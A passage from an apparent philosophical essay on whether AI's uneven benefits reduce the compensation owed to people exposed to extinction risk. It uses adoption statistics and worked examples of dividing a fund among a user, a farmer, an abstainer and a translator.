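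Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons operate on patients who agree, and one patient's consent doesn't permit them to operate on another who refuses.

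Bostrom's argument is nevertheless the best reply to the view that AI's benefits are pure benefits, like Shiffrin's gold from the sky. If superintelligence would save people from an otherwise certain death, building it would be more like a rescue. But nobody has yet received any of the 1,360 extra years, and people will receive them only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If a patient dies in surgery, the years he could have gained may have made the operation a reasonable gamble, but they don't compensate him or reduce any compensation the surgeon owes.

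### The same risk taken again and again

Jones and Bostrom mostly weigh one extinction risk against all the benefits AI might bring. But companies release one model after another, and each release may carry its own risk. Aaronson's 2% limit covers AI development as a whole, and in his 2025 paper Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for one company's new model, it would presumably also be acceptable for its next model and for each of its rivals' models.

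If each release carries a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. Three releases carry a combined risk of 5.9%, already above the 4.9% that Jones's model allows for 10% growth when γ is 2. Seventeen carry about 29%, which uses up all the risk the model allows for that growth combined with a halved death rate. A developer that weighed the entire promised benefit against each new 2% risk would count the same cures and wealth every time. Each release could look worthwhile on its own, but humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them.

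## How unequal access to AI changes the answer

Nearly everyone bears the risk from AI, but most people don't use it. Even if AI's benefits were large enough on average to offset the risk, they wouldn't offset it for people who had received none.

### Who uses AI

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's next release. About two-thirds of humanity is in that age range, so roughly a billion people in it use generative AI and more than four billion do not.

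Microsoft starts from anonymised activity on its own software and adjusts it for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists some limits of this method. People count only if they have a minimum amount of tracked activity, but that activity need not involve AI, so someone who rarely opens a chatbot may count the same as someone who works with one all day. Countries with too little data get a regional average, and the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

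In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North, a group of mostly rich countries, used generative AI, compared with 13.1% in the Global South. A year later the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, widening the gap from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But use rose by about a quarter in both groups, so people in the North remained roughly 1.75 times as likely to use AI. Use also varies considerably among rich countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States.

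Anthropic's AI Usage Index divides a country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person tended to score 0.7% higher. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person of another would score about 62% higher.

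Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that income does not explain the differences in AI adoption among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. A distributor therefore can't safely use national income as a proxy for who has benefited.

Occupation gives some indication of how use varies with education. For its June 2026 *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 people who use Claude fairly often. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans, while drivers, builders and kitchen staff were underrepresented. The survey covers only Claude users who chose to answer, so it can't show what share of builders use AI. Microsoft's figures leave out everyone over 64, including the user's 85-year-old grandmother.

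Many people can't use AI because they aren't online. The UN's digital technology agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion remain offline. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. Among people aged 15 to 24 it is 86%, compared with 74% among everyone else. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual target of 2%.

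The farmer is one of those 2 billion people, but most people who don't use AI are online. If people online in the Global South used AI at the same rate as people online in the North, about 20% of the South's working-age population would use it instead of 15.4%, which would close less than half the gap. This comparison is rough because Microsoft uses internet access to build its estimates. Still, cost, language, skill and lack of interest must keep many connected people from using AI, and some object to it, as the abstainer does.

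### What reaches people who don't use it

People can benefit from AI without using it, and the best evidence of this comes from medicine. Patients in the Taiwanese trial did not need to know how to use AI, because their doctors received its alerts. But they had to be in a hospital with the necessary equipment, which the farmer's district clinic may not have.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes benefits that could reach people like him. With Claude's help, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on the current outbreak of a rare Ebola strain in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that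 more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

These are a company's accounts of its own product, and they mostly describe faster work and better information. The dashboard helps a woman in Burkina Faso only if somebody acts on it and a midwife attends the birth as a result. To estimate the value of that help, we would need to know how many more women gave birth with a health worker present because of the dashboard.

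The company also reports that security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing them could protect anyone whose bank or clinic runs that software, including people who have never used a computer. But AI also helps attackers, and to the extent that it does, the fixes only bring people back towards the safety they had before.

The evidence on prices is more indirect. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded code changes to GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, and suggests that AI makes software cheaper to build. The farmer gains only if cheaper software lowers a seed company's costs and competition makes the company pass the saving on to him. The number of uploads doesn't show that this has happened.

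### Lost income

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* includes interviews with a technical support specialist in the United States, who describes losing a job because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system, and a freelancer whom Claude helped get a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. These stories show that large gains and losses occur, but not how often.

Totals for a whole occupation can hide such losses. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025, to a record 2.2 million. Hiring other people didn't help the developers who lost their jobs to AI that year. A distributor therefore can't conclude from good employment figures that the translator has lost nothing. It also can't pay him merely because people fear such losses. In the June survey, people early in their careers were the most worried about losing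 their jobs, but their worry doesn't show that they have lost anything.

AI's future economic effects can only be modeled, as Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* does for the American economy in 2030. In the model, even if AI roughly doubles normal growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. If growth is faster than any in economic history, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers such as the translator. If that is right, the fastest progress would bring some people their largest gains and others their largest losses. Experts also consider this kind of progress the most dangerous.

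### Spreading risks and benefits fairly

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, worry that talk of human extinction distracts from how fairly AI's risks and benefits are spread now. They want societies to take both seriously and pay special attention to historically disadvantaged groups. Their example of exclusion is Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access. They cite a 2018 estimate that an American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generated none.

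This affects indirect benefits as well as direct ones. If developers train and test a medical system without data from the farmer's country, it may work less well for him even when a doctor uses it on his behalf. He could then benefit less from the same system than someone in a rich country.

Jecker and colleagues also question who decides what is fair. They cite a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country appeared. They point out that some African moral traditions may condemn imposing sacrifices on one person to help many, because membership of the group gives each person exceptional value. This reasoning supports something like individualist weighing on different grounds, and makes it harder to answer the farmer by saying that AI has been good for humanity on average.

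They are open to counting benefits. They think AI's possible benefits are at least as likely as its existential risks, and that slowing development could deprive people of those benefits. Their remedies for displaced creative work are mainly to support human artists and require openness about how a work was made. Their argument favours giving the farmer priority, but they propose no formula for how much compensation he or anyone else should receive.

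### What each of the four people is owed

Suppose each person starts with a claim of 100. The user has gained 60 beyond what she paid. The farmer and the abstainer have each gained 10 indirectly, through things like cheaper goods. The translator has gained 30 from AI tools but lost 70 in income, so he is 40 worse off.

| | Net benefit | If benefits cancel | If benefits reduce | If benefits leave it untouched |
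|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Farmer | 10 | 0 or 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Abstainer | 10 | 0 or 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Translator | −40 | 100 | 100, or 140 if his loss counts | 100 |

If any gain cancels a claim, the farmer is owed nothing. Hansson's equity condition requires that he have had a fair share of the benefits. His gain of 10 looks too small next to the user's 60, so under that condition he is owed the full 100.

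Any such cutoff leaves people just above it far worse off overall than people just below it, even though they benefited slightly more from AI. Suppose a gain of 50 counts as a fair share. Someone who has gained 49 then receives 100 and ends up with 149, while someone who has gained 51 receives nothing and ends up with 51. Reducing claims gradually avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it to cancelling them outright.

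The user's full 60 can count only against the risk from past models. In the earlier example, $20 of her $600 depended on the newest frontier work. The same share of 60 is 2, so she would still be owed 98 for the risk from the next model.

A fund may not have enough money to pay everyone in full. If benefits reduce claims, the four people are owed 40, 90, 90 and 100, or 320 altogether. Suppose the fund has only 160. It could pay everyone the same amount regardless of benefits, pay each person half of what they are owed, or pay each person 40 less than they are owed.

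| How the fund divides 160 | User | Farmer | Abstainer | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| In proportion to remaining claims | 20 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Everyone equally short of their claim | 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| In proportion, with the translator's loss added | 17.8 | 40 | 40 | 62.2 |

The fund could also measure everyone's benefits and then pay each person the same amount until it had met their claim. With these numbers, everyone would again get 40, because the user is still owed exactly 40. Measuring benefits would not have changed anyone's payment, so the choice of how to divide the fund can matter as much as the decision to subtract benefits.

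Whether an offset saves developers money depends on how they fund compensation. If they must pay every claim in full, subtracting benefits lowers their bill from 400 to 320. If they have already agreed to put 160 into a fund, they pay 160 either way, and the offset only moves money from the user to the other three. The objection that offsetting rewards reckless developers therefore applies to the first arrangement, but mostly not to the second, provided developers' contributions depend on the risk they create.

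### When AI has made someone worse off

The argument for raising the translator's claim to 140 is that an offset should work in both directions. If the distributor subtracts the user's gains to account for AI's overall effect on her, it should also add the translator's losses. Keeping his claim at 100 would treat someone who has lost 40 because of AI the same as someone whom AI has neither helped nor harmed.

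But he might have lost the same work to ordinary translation software, without any race towards superintelligence. People who lose customers to a cheaper competitor usually have no claim against that competitor, although a society may choose to help them. Adding his loss to the risk claim would assume that the developer owes him for it, which has not been settled.

In a fixed fund, other exposed people would also pay for the translator's lost income. Raising his claim to 140 increases his payment from 50 to 62.2, and the farmer and the abstainer lose 5 each. The farmer took none of the translator's work, so it seems unfair to charge him for the loss. With a separate claim, the money could come from the companies and clients that gained from the change, perhaps through unemployment insurance or a tax on their savings. Unlike a claim for a catastrophe that may never happen, a separate claim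 could also wait until somebody had lost income.

If claims for AI risk and for losses at work are handled separately, a person's gains from AI at work should count first against his losses there. Suppose the distributor instead subtracts the translator's gain of 30 from his risk claim of 100, pays him 70, and tells him to seek compensation for his loss of 70 elsewhere. If nobody else pays, AI will have left him 40 worse off at work, yet the distributor will have treated him as someone who gained 30. Counting the gain against the loss first leaves him with his full risk claim of 100 and a separate claim for the remaining 40.

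### A benefit someone could have had

The abstainer could have gained as much from AI as the user. Suppose the distributor counts the 60 she could have had instead of the 10 she received. Her claim would then count as 40, total claims would fall to 270, and a proportional division would pay 23.7 each to her and the user, 53.3 to the farmer and 59.3 to the translator.

The farmer might find this fair. When the distributor counts only what she received, he gets 45, or 8.3 less. He never had a choice about using AI, so he could ask why her choice should reduce his payment. People often think that those who turn down an opportunity should bear the loss rather than pass it on to others.

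The abstainer can reply that she already bears the consequence of refusing, which is doing without the chatbot. A service she has never used has not made her better off, so there is no benefit to subtract from her claim. The farmer receives a smaller payment because the abstainer has a larger unmet claim, just as would happen if the abstainer had lived in a village without internet access. She seems to be right about this, and the distributor should count only benefits that people have taken up.

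An unused service can still have some value. The abstainer might be glad that she could turn to a chatbot if she were seriously ill one night, much as people value a nearby hospital they hope never to need. If she would use it then, the distributor could reasonably count the option as a benefit, though one worth much less than 60.

Counting available benefits would also require a rule for when a benefit is available. In tests that Microsoft cites, an early ChatGPT model answered 70% of questions correctly in English but only 50% in Japanese. A later model scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. Microsoft thinks the model's improvement in Japanese helped increase AI use in Japan. A Japanese speaker who gave up on the early model turned down a worse service than an English speaker who did the same. People with poor connections or little education may also technically have access but get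 very little from it.

### Individual accounts or equal shares

Calculating an exact offset would require knowing what each person had gained from AI. AI companies have much of this information. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world AI use are concentrated in a handful of labs, and describes a trial in which three outside research groups used a privacy-protecting tool to study patterns of use.

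Such patterns would not show what a particular person had gained. To value the user's blood-test explanation, a distributor would have to know that she had asked for it, what the chatbot told her, and whether it changed what she did. Few people would want to give a payments office that information. The companies that owed the money would also hold most of the evidence that could reduce their payments.

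Counting how much people use AI would be less intrusive but also less accurate. In work conversations with Claude, a typical explanation requires about a fifth as much processed text as the median conversation, while building an app requires more than three times as much. Measured by text, someone who built an app for a failed hobby project would appear to have gained about fifteen times as much as someone whose life was saved by a short medical explanation.

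People could also hide their AI use. The user could borrow a friend's account or run an open-weight model on her own computer. This would be easiest for people with money and technical skill, so the offset would most reduce the claims of people who were honest or didn't know how to hide their use. The farmer's gains would be even harder to measure, because he doesn't know whether AI contributed to his vaccine.

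Individual accounts also cost money. If assessing each of the four people costs 5, the fund falls from 160 to 140. In proportion to their remaining claims, the user now gets 17.5, the farmer and the abstainer 39.4 each, and the translator 43.8. The farmer would have received 40 from equal shares, so he is slightly worse off under individual accounts, even though they were meant to favour him. With these claims, he gets less than an equal share of the full fund whenever assessment uses more than about 11% of it.

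All this measurement would achieve little for claims about the danger from the next model. If only 2 of the user's 60 in benefits counts against their claim, and nothing the others have received depends on further frontier work, the four claims are 98, 100, 100 and 100. Even if the assessments were free, a fund of 160 would then pay the user 39.4 and everyone else 40.2, which is almost the same as equal shares of 40.

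Adjusting payments by country would be cheaper than assessing individuals, but it would charge many people for benefits that others had received. About a third of working-age Americans use AI, so a deduction from every American's payment would mostly fall on people who don't. Collecting more from those who gain and paying everyone the same would be better. A levy on AI companies' revenue would probably raise subscription prices, and heavy users who bought more would contribute more. Nobody would need to read their conversations, though the levy would largely miss people who run free models at home.

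A fund that paid everyone an equal share would still have to get the money to them. Only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, so paying through an app would miss many of those who had gained least from AI. The fund would have to pay some people through local offices or village agents, as other cash programs do.

### Access that comes later

Wider access would help the farmer, but it might take a long time. Use in the Global South rose by about three percentage points over the past year. At that pace, it would take about four years to reach the North's current level. The gap within the United States could close sooner. In its January 2026 *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude use per person might become equal across the states in two to five years if the trend continued.

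Equal access might not bring equal benefits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. This may be partly because people who benefit most are more likely to keep using it. But if experience does improve results, someone who starts in 2030 will be years behind people who started in 2024.

Suppose the risk gives the farmer a new claim of 100 every year and he gains 10 a year indirectly. After four years he is owed 360. He then gets a phone and an AI service worth another 50 a year, and his claim for each later year falls to 40, the same as the user's. But he is still owed the 360 from the years when he bore the risk without the service.

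A developer might argue that the service should also count towards the old debt. It has a point if the cheap model on his phone was developed from the dangerous ones built while he was offline, because the benefit then depends partly on the earlier risk. But his gains of 60 a year don't cover each new claim of 100, so counting everything together would leave the debt growing by 40 a year. If his gains rose to 160 a year, the 60 left after each new claim would clear the old debt of 360 in six years, though he would get no interest for the delay.

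What the farmer is owed for past risk matters less if the risk soon ends, and more if he dies before he gets access to AI. Jecker and colleagues add that a focus on the benefits poor countries lack can distract from the harms AI does there. If a government gave the farmer a phone and a free chatbot, it would solve his lack of access, but he would be in as much danger from the next model as before.
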